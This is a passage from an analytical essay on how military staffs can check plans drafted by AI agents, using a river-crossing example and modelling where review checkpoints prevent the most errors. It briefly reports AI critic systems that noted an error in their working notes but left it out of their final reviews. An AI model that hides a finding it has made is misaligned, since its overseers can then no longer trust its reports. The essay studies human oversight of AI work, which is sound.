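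If agents save a brigade staff eight of its 24 hours, the commander can give those hours to the engineers and supply officers to check the plan. He can also give them to the battalions or attack earlier. Each choice has military value, so those hours will probably go to something other than checking unless he reserves time for review in the planning timeline.

### Training and explanations

The difference between West Point cadets and the public suggests that training helps, but Kahn and colleagues did not assign anyone to receive training, and the two groups differed in other ways. The cadets got 77% of their practice rounds right, compared with 52% for the public, and they took the survey in 2025, three years after the public did. In the researchers' model, practice scores did not predict who would follow wrong advice, so skill at the task may not explain the gap.

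The cadets changed their answers in 8.5% of cases when the researchers described the aid as well tested, and in 4.6% when they described it as still in testing. Whether the advice came from a human or an AI made almost no difference. Relying on such descriptions to decide whom to trust is sensible if they are accurate, but in this experiment they did not indicate whether the advice was right.

A short introduction to AI could even increase reliance, since Horowitz and Kahn found that people with moderate knowledge switched their answers most often. They compared different people at one time, so their finding does not show how an officer's reliance changes as he learns.

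Wilcox and Metcalf recommend that planners break models in training before using them in operations. Officers would then see for themselves how a tool fails, for example when it has to stay within limits on fuel or distance. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lends some support to this, noting that early experiences with a system strongly shape how people use it later. In DASH-3, by contrast, officers who began as skeptics came to trust the tools as they saw them work.

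No study has measured the effect of this training on military planners. A staff college could measure it by planting known errors in an agent's drafts and counting how many each class finds. Repeating the exercise would show how quickly the benefit fades.

Explanations of an AI's advice have mixed effects. In *Black Box Warfare*, they reduced distrust and encouraged people to evaluate the advice more thoughtfully. But less distrust is harmful when the advice is wrong. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which explanations sometimes increased over-reliance, but reduced it when checking the AI's answer was easy compared with doing the task alone.

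An agent's explanation therefore helps the engineer when he can use it to check the plan. A link to the row in the bridge table lets him see within seconds that the limit is 50 tons, but a paragraph on why tanks should lead the attack may persuade him without helping him check whether the bridge can hold them.

*Trusting the Tool* also reports that people rely less on AI when they have to decide before they see its answer. With the load limit, for example, the engineer would write down the figure from the report before opening the agent's draft. This takes little time for a few critical facts, but checking every fact this way would mean doing the mission analysis by hand.

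Labeling a draft as machine-written may change how closely people read it. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) found that experts' beliefs about a text's origin affected how much they edited it. It also cites an experiment in which evaluators rated identical passages lower when they were labeled as AI-written. A label might make officers more skeptical, but extra edits are useful only if they remove errors.

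### A second model as critic

Language models can review far more text than an officer can, but they also miss errors. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best AI system caught 71 and the worst caught 30. Together, the systems caught 93, because some caught errors that others missed.

Other tests gave lower results. In *ProReviewer* (2026), the best system found the error in 27% of 115 papers that contained one error each. That system ran on a small model, which may explain part of the difference. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) found large gaps between systems on the same papers. The best caught 57% to 73% of subtle errors, while the weakest missed most of the blatant ones.

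Critics probably do worse in real use than on tests with planted errors. In *Beyond Imitation* (2026), every system performed worse on real mistakes than on planted contradictions. People who examined 50 of the planted passages found that 34% fit poorly with the surrounding sentences, which may have made them easier to detect.

Combining several critics also combines their false alarms, which Litvak did not measure. If five critics each catch the wrong load limit but also raise 20 mistaken objections each, the engineer could have up to 100 mistaken objections to read. After the first few dozen, he might start dismissing objections without opening the report. A critic is more useful if each objection cites a specific line in a source document, so the engineer can dismiss the mistaken ones quickly.

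A critic may notice an error but fail to report it. *ProReviewer* lists cases in which the system recorded an error in its working notes but left it out of the final review. A staff could have software pass on every discrepancy in the notes that involves a critical fact, such as a bridge's load limit, even if the critic's summary omits it.

Critics are least reliable on omissions. The seven errors that every system missed in Litvak's test were all places where he had deleted information. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* found the same weakness in models that checked AI-written clinical notes. The researchers changed what the model checked, how it answered, how many votes it took and how they worded the instructions, and also had a program rewrite those instructions. None of this made detection good enough to use.

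The physicians also missed most omissions, but they caught them about as often as other errors. A staff could therefore use models to compare numbers and times, and ask officers to focus on what is missing. For the river crossing, an officer who has run one before could look for jobs the agent left out, such as traffic control.

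## Where checks would have to be placed

Finding an error helps only if the staff still has time to fix it. The table follows the five errors in the river-crossing plan through the existing checkpoints on the brigade's 72-hour timeline. The headquarters issues its order at hour 24, the battalions give their backbriefs around hour 40, and the rehearsal ends at hour 60. According to the U.S. Army article on preventable planning problems, FM 5-0 proposes 30% of planning time for mission analysis, which would end that step at about hour 7.

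| Error | Where it arises | Earliest chance to see it | Where the existing checkpoints would probably catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load limit of 80 tons instead of 50 | Mission analysis | Mission analysis, if somebody opens the engineer report | Nowhere, unless a scout or engineer happens to know the true limit |
| Fuel convoy treated as certain | Mission analysis | Mission analysis, if somebody asks who confirmed the time | Backbrief or supply rehearsal |
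| No unit assigned to traffic control | Mission analysis | Mission analysis brief, if an officer remembers a similar crossing | Wargame, if the staff plays the bridge in detail; otherwise the rehearsal |
| Tanks at 0500, smoke at 0600 | Orders production | Comparison of the annexes before the commander signs | Backbrief or rehearsal |
| Battalion commander misreads the intent | Battalion headquarters, after the order | Confirmation brief | Confirmation brief or backbrief |

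The conflicting times and the misread intent arise late, and a suitable checkpoint follows soon after each. The errors from mission analysis go unchecked for much longer. The wargame, which starts around hour 12, may catch the missing task. But the convoy's arrival time could go unquestioned for 33 hours, until the backbriefs, and the load limit may never come up.

### Four gaps in the process

The widest gap is between mission analysis and course of action (COA) development. In the Center for Army Lessons Learned handbook, mission analysis has eighteen parts. The brief is the fourteenth and the warning order is the last, so a staff could check its facts between the brief and the order. An engineer who finds the 50-ton limit at that point has to correct only one entry.

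The same error is harder to correct at each later checkpoint. According to the U.S. Army article, a hard question raised at the confirmation brief or backbrief is "inconvenient but fixable", while one raised at the rehearsal requires an amending order. Some units discover the problem only in the review after the battle.

A check is also needed wherever one agent passes its work to another. The face-to-face handover that Harrell wants between planning cells takes fifteen minutes and lets the new team ask questions, but an agent that receives a summary will usually build on it without questioning it. The staff can give the receiving agent the source documents as well as the summary, and have a program flag any critical number that is no longer linked to a source. An officer then needs to review only the flagged numbers.

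An error in a warning order spreads to other headquarters. An older Army text, *Military Decision Making Process Brief*, requires warning orders after receipt of the mission, after mission analysis and after COA approval, so that several levels can plan at once. If the brigade has five battalions, a mistaken 80-ton limit in the second warning order reaches five staffs at hour 7. Each staff could plan from it for 17 hours before the brigade issues its order, for a total of 85 hours.

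For fast-moving combat, Harrell recommends giving the first warning order by voice and merging the other two, which leaves one written warning order to check instead of three. If the merged order waits until the commander has approved a course of action, the battalions won't start work on it until after the wargame. But he wants it issued early enough for planners to request air and artillery support 72 to 96 hours before execution, so an error in it could also reach the headquarters that provide that support.

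The last gap comes after late changes, which may never reach the people who wrote the plan. The U.S. Army article describes an infantry battalion's rehearsal in Hohenfels, Germany, before a night attack in which four companies had to use the same route. One company commander asked in what order they would enter the objective. The senior officers had overlooked this and quickly devised an answer. After they left, the four company commanders settled several other serious gaps in the plan among themselves, but none of their agreements reached the battalion's leaders. A check after a late change should therefore cover both the changed entry and everyone whose plan depends on it.

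### One check and forty steps

Suppose a staff can add only one check. Its plan takes 40 steps, each with a 1% chance of error, and the first 12 steps are mission analysis. A hundred such plans would contain about 40 errors, 12 of them from mission analysis. A check after step 40 could catch all 40 errors, while a check after step 12 could catch only the 12 from mission analysis, or 30%.

If each check finds 60% of the errors present, the check after step 12 finds about seven and the check after step 40 finds 24. This example assumes the staff can repair every error found after step 12, because no other work depends on the faulty parts yet. After step 40, the staff has time to repair only some of the errors found.

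| Share of late finds the staff can still repair | Errors the late check prevents | Errors the early check prevents |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4.8 | 7.2 |
| 30% | 7.2 | 7.2 |
| 50% | 12 | 7.2 |
| 80% | 19.2 | 7.2 |

The late check prevents more errors only if the staff can still repair over 30% of what it finds. More generally, the break-even share is

r = m × (d₁ / d₂),

where m is the share of all damage that comes from errors made before the early check, and d₁ and d₂ are the detection rates of the early and late checks. In the table, m is 30% and the two rates are equal.

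In practice, some errors do more damage than others. If a mission analysis error does three times as much damage as a later one, the 12 early errors count as 36 out of 64, and the break-even share rises to 56%. The early check may also have a higher detection rate, because its reviewers have fewer entries to read. The next table changes one condition at a time.

| Condition | Late check is better if the staff can repair more than |
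|---|---|
| All errors equal | 30% of its finds |
| Early check finds 80%, late check finds 50% | 48% |
| Half of all errors arise in mission analysis | 50% |
| Mission analysis errors do three times the damage | 56% |

Inherited errors strengthen the case for the early check, but they also give late reviewers more chances to notice a problem. Suppose each mission analysis error causes two more errors later in the plan. If late reviewers repair only the errors they see, the break-even share is again 56%. If they instead trace any error they notice back to the root and repair the whole chain, they catch 94% of these chains (1 − 0.4³), and the break-even share falls to 43%.

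Late repairs are also likely to fail most often for the errors that matter most, such as an error about a load limit that calls for a floating bridge. Suppose mission analysis errors do three times as much damage as other errors, and the staff can repair only 20% of those it finds late. The early check then prevents more damage than the late one, even if the staff can repair all the other errors it finds late.

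A staff with two checks to place should put one early and one late. If it can repair 30% of the errors it finds late, this arrangement prevents about 13 errors per hundred plans, compared with about ten for two early checks or two late ones.

The least realistic assumption may be that all steps are equally error-prone. *Stop Using AI. Start Commanding It* (Nichols, 2026) cites results from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Claude Mythos Preview solved a 30-hour robotics task in all six attempts but twice failed a ten-second task that a model three years older had solved. A staff therefore can't assume that an agent will get easy-looking steps right, such as copying a load limit. Nichols, whose own agents are a hobby, recommends qualifying agents on tasks from real missions. A staff could also use those test results to decide which steps most need a check.

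### What each check should compare

Even a well-placed check finds little if it compares the agent's draft with other products made from that draft.

Facts have to be checked against the source document, which the engineer should read before he sees the agent's figure. A staff with 60 facts in its mission analysis could start with those that would make the course of action fail if they were wrong. If there are 12 of these and each takes five minutes to look up, two officers could check them in half an hour. A fact as important as the load limit should also be checked against a second source, in case the first is wrong.

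Calculations need a separate tool. Donovan, whose plan ignored resource limits in the Army War College's July 2025 game, had shown a related weakness in a weeklong classified wargame there in late May. It guessed movement times from its data instead of calculating them, according to *Responsibly Pursuing Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI) for the War Fight*. It also lacked geospatial reasoning. An ordinary movement program can calculate the crossing time from the number of vehicles, their spacing and their speed.

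The program needs inputs from the source documents too, so the staff should check the facts before it checks the calculations.

There may be no document to check assumptions and missing tasks against. A reviewer who has not seen the agent's draft can instead list what has to be true, and what somebody has to do, for the crossing to succeed. An experienced supply officer would probably write that the fuel has to arrive on time, and somebody who has run a crossing would write that the columns need traffic control. The staff then looks for each item in the draft. A reviewer who reads the draft first is more likely to judge the items it lists than to think of others.

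The U.S. Army article shows how such a reviewer should examine a task. An inexperienced staff ordered to cross a river only writes "conduct river crossing" on its list. A mature staff asks where the river is narrow enough for a bridge, whether the approaches are solid, how steep the banks are, and whether the crossing comes early or late in the movement. An agent could easily produce the first kind of list, and it would match the order.

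The article also recommends that intelligence officers use different colors for what they know about the enemy and what they only expect. A staff could do the same for its whole mission analysis, with one color for facts someone has checked and another for everything else. The convoy's arrival time would stay in the second color until the supply unit confirmed it.

The commander's own estimate works in a similar way if he writes it from the original documents before reading the agent's draft. Half a page is enough to list the main tasks, the greatest risks and the few facts the operation depends on. He can then ask the staff about each difference between the two.

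Three staff officers of the 3rd Brigade Combat Team, 101st Airborne Division, writing for the Modern War Institute, describe how they used AI at the Army's training center at Fort Polk, Louisiana. They talked the plan through first, and an AI tool then drafted the order from a transcript of their discussion. Officers who work this way have thought about the problem before they see a draft, and they can compare the draft with the transcript. But the transcript may still contain a wrong load limit if an earlier tool supplied it.

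### Measuring detection with planted errors

Testing whether a check works requires knowing which errors the draft contains. An instructor can plant errors in a draft, keep a sealed list of them and count how many the reviewers catch. If they catch 12 of 20, the estimated detection rate is 60%, but with so few errors the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39% to 78%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to 50–69%.

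The count also gives a rough estimate of how many real errors remain. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of the planted errors and also find nine real ones. If real errors are as easy to spot as planted ones, the draft contained about 15 (9 / 0.6), and six remain. If the reviewers catch only 40% of real errors, the draft contained more than 22, and over 13 remain. The second estimate may be more accurate, because AI reviewers have done worse on real mistakes than on planted ones.

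The planted errors should therefore resemble the ones that agents make. An instructor could collect mistakes from earlier exercises and plant wrong figures, unconfirmed claims, missing tasks and conflicting times. It would be useful to record results separately for each kind, because a staff that catches nine out of ten wrong figures might still miss most omissions.

Counting the errors that reviewers notice measures only part of a reset. The instructor should also record whether the reviewers traced each error to its root, whether they corrected every product that depended on it, and how many correct entries they challenged. Without that last count, a reviewer could get a perfect score by objecting to everything.

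Planting errors belongs in exercises, because a planted 80-ton limit that slipped into a live plan would be as dangerous as a real error. Regular exercises could also keep officers practiced at finding errors when a reliable agent makes few real ones.

### Red teams

Checking a plan against its source documents does not test the plan's reasoning. Red teams had that job, and Gerber describes their rise and decline. In 2004, after the failures of planning for Iraq, the Army founded the University of Foreign Military and Cultural Studies to teach planners to recognize bias and challenge assumptions. Within a decade, many of the US military's major commands had adopted similar methods. Joint doctrine encouraged commanders to use red teams for independent review, but the school closed in 2021 without a designated successor. Many commands kept the groups that play the enemy but dropped those that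 questioned the command's own reasoning.

Gerber attributes the decline to a lack of time and resources and to resistance from people who disliked having their plans challenged. She thinks AI makes the practice more necessary, because a model can produce confident plans from assumptions that nobody has validated.

She proposes requiring planners to present the red team's findings to the commander and to write down their reasons for setting any of them aside. She bases these rules on Intelligence Community Directive 203, a standard for US intelligence analysis. As she describes it, the 2015 revision requires intelligence products to identify their core assumptions, present credible alternatives and record why the analysts rejected them.

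In the river crossing, a red team might ask what happens if the fuel convoy is six hours late. Under the present process, the planners can agree that this is possible and carry on. If they had to write down why they were setting the question aside, they would need a reason, such as the name of the supply officer who confirmed the arrival time. An officer who looked for that name would learn that nobody had confirmed it. The red team would be less likely to catch the 80-ton limit, because it tests reasoning and might well accept the figure as a fact.

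Written reasons can also become a formality. Gerber cites a 2024 study by the research institute Data & Society, which found that organizations often adopt red teaming for appearances. She does not show that the intelligence standard has made analysis more accurate. A planner with a language model could within seconds produce a persuasive reason for rejecting any finding. The rule would work better if each reason had to cite evidence that somebody else could look up.

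Her proposals are for commands that plan continuously, and a brigade with 24 hours to plan cannot maintain a separate red team. She suggests permanent teams only for commands with constant, high-stakes planning, such as those for Europe and the Indo-Pacific. Others could use outside reviewers or planners with some training, which might begin with a two-hour module. For a brigade, this could mean one trained officer who did not work on the draft and who briefs the commander directly.

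She also wants an assumption audit whenever a command reviews a plan, with forecasts to signal when an assumption should be rechecked. A brigade could use a simpler trigger, such as reopening the fuel plan if the convoy has not passed a certain town by 2200.

### The cost in time

The main objection to these checks is that they take time. Because a headquarters should leave two-thirds of the available time to its subordinates, every check must either fit into the brigade's 24 hours or use some of the battalions' 48. The durations below are invented.

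| Check | When | Elapsed time |
|---|---|---|
| Critical facts against source documents | Before the second warning order | 30 minutes |
| Draft against the reviewer's own list of tasks and assumptions | Before the second warning order | 20 minutes |
| Calculations in a separate tool | Before the decision brief | 15 minutes |
| Annexes against each other | Before the commander signs | 30 minutes |

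Together the checks take 95 minutes, or about 7% of the brigade's planning time. Doctrine already calls for comparing the annexes, so the checks add 65 minutes. That seems manageable, although the brigade at Fort Polk took about 23 hours for each of its three orders even with AI and would have had little time to spare.

Checks are harder to fit into shorter operations. If the brigade has 12 hours before execution, its share is four hours, and the same checks take up 40% of it. The units below have even less time. *An Approach to Rapid Company and Platoon Planning* (Perez, 2025) describes companies and platoons that have to plan within one to two hours of receiving an amended order. A half-hour delay at brigade could take away half of such a company's planning time. The U.S. Army article reports that inexperienced staffs consistently left subordinates less than their two-thirds of the available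 time, even without extra checks.

Gerber replies that checking finds problems early, when they are easier to fix than in battle. This is true when there is a problem to find, but a check takes time whether or not it finds one. The two checks before the second warning order take 50 minutes. If they catch a wrong load limit that would otherwise go unnoticed until the backbrief, they save a battalion up to 33 hours of misdirected planning. If they have a 3% chance of doing this, they save more time on average than they take. But a commander who expects an attack within the hour may not be able to spare 50 minutes, even if the checks save time on average.

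The brigade can often avoid the delay by sending the warning order on time and labeling what it has not checked. It might write "bridge limit unconfirmed; do not commit tanks to this route before 0800". The battalions can then start on everything else.

Checks also have to work when the meeting schedule breaks down. The Center for Army Lessons Learned's *Staff Processes in Large-Scale Combat Operations Part 1* describes a hypothetical division that loses half its bridging equipment midway through a river crossing. Its next meeting to develop courses of action is three hours away, and the next amended order will not come out for another 14 hours. In exercises, trainers saw working groups whose results were out of date by the time the commander had to decide. The paper recommends that divisions hold fewer meetings when the fighting is intense and keep their running estimates accurate at all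 times.

It therefore makes sense to attach checks to stored facts and to the release of orders instead of to meetings. An engineer who updates the load limit in his running estimate would record its source at the same time, so the number is ready when somebody needs it at night. The Center for Army Lessons Learned also suggests full, reduced and minimal meeting schedules for different tempos, and checks could follow the same pattern. In the most intense periods, the staff might confirm by radio only the two or three facts that could wreck the operation if they were wrong.

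More time does not guarantee a better plan. In the U.S. Army article, an airborne battalion wrote its order for seizing an airfield weeks in advance. Beyond the parachute drop, the plan was little more than a route to the airfield and a circle around it. After the exercise, the trainer had the commander and staff draw the plan they wished they had used, and in 15 minutes they produced a much better one. They had hindsight, but asking a question such as "How will you control the fight once you get there?" beforehand would have taken almost no time.

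### More approvals and more misplaced trust

Adding checks can also make errors harder to remove. Each approval gives later readers another reason to believe the plan, and each reviewer may rely on the others. Three reviewers who each independently catch 25% of errors together catch 58% (1 − 0.75³), slightly fewer than one reviewer who catches 60%. Readers may still trust the order more after three reviews because it has three signatures.

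A weak check can let more errors through than no check if it makes the next staff less vigilant. Suppose a battalion staff would catch 20% of the brigade's errors in a draft that it knows nobody has checked, but only 5% in an approved one. The check would then have to catch about 16% of the errors (0.15 / 0.95) just to offset the battalion's reduced vigilance. These rates are invented, but a staff college could measure the real ones by giving two groups the same draft with planted errors and marking only one copy as approved.

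Weak checks are probably common when people are tired. The U.S. Army article says that wargames usually take place late at night and that participants soon answer "no change" at every turn. The planner enters that answer in the synchronization matrix, where it looks the same as the result of a careful discussion. The article recommends asking participants whether they are sure and naming something specific they may have overlooked.

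The objection is stronger against general approvals, such as a signature on the whole plan, than against a narrow statement of who checked what. If the order records that Captain Lee read the 50-ton limit in the engineer report at 0630 and that nobody has confirmed the convoy, the battalion knows what it can rely on and what to check itself. A brigade that adds such a check could also drop a briefing in which staff no longer find errors, which would save time and remove an empty approval.

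### What the rules require

The Pentagon has been more specific in encouraging the use of AI than in telling planners how to check the results. On 9 December 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced GenAI.mil, a generative AI platform for the armed forces, in a memorandum (Arroyo, 2025, *Hegseth Memo Instructs Defense Dept. to Use Military AI Platform*). The platform had 1.5 million users within six months, according to Nichols.

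The U.S. Army's *Chief Information Officer Guidance on Generative Artificial Intelligence and Large Language Models* (2024) warns that these tools invent data that looks authentic and requires "a robust review process" for them. It says the process "may include" human expertise, but not whether a person has to take part. Guidance from the U.S. Army (2025) requires annual training in subjects such as information security and records management, and says personnel are expected to learn to use AI responsibly. Marine Corps University makes its students, faculty and staff responsible for evaluating the accuracy of AI output, but its policy covers academic work.

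The most detailed requirement applies to software. A Pentagon instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026 treats AI-generated code as unverified input, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. A person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to safety or security. Development teams remain accountable for the code and must record which models, versions and significant datasets they used.

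A similar rule for plans would treat the agent's mission analysis as unverified until an officer had checked its critical facts, and would require a record of each fact's source. No public Army or joint doctrine from 2025 or 2026 appears to require this before a warning order goes out. The rule for code would need some changes, because a staff cannot test most of its plan the way programmers test software.

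Targeting doctrine, which covers how the armed forces choose what to strike, has shifted toward speed. A revision approved in April 2026 describes future systems in which AI starts actions and people monitor them, according to a Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The revision calls for clear ethical guidelines on AI-enhanced decisions but does not supply them. According to Mail.ru's *Bloomberg*, a Russian summary of the same report, the doctrine also warns against relying too heavily on AI output without human control. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always involved in critical operational decisions. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that critics raised this concern at a hearing in Washington in September.

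Army Cyber Command, which runs and defends the Army's networks, decides task by task what a person has to check. Its commander, Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, described the practice at a conference in October, according to MeriTalk (2026). His staff watch how the agents perform, retrain them when necessary and gradually let them do more on their own. For now, a person is still involved in all of their work, and each team of agents checks in with its human team daily. A brigade could use the same method to decide which planning steps need a check, but it would have to check more often, because with 24 hours to plan, it might send out the order before a daily review took place.
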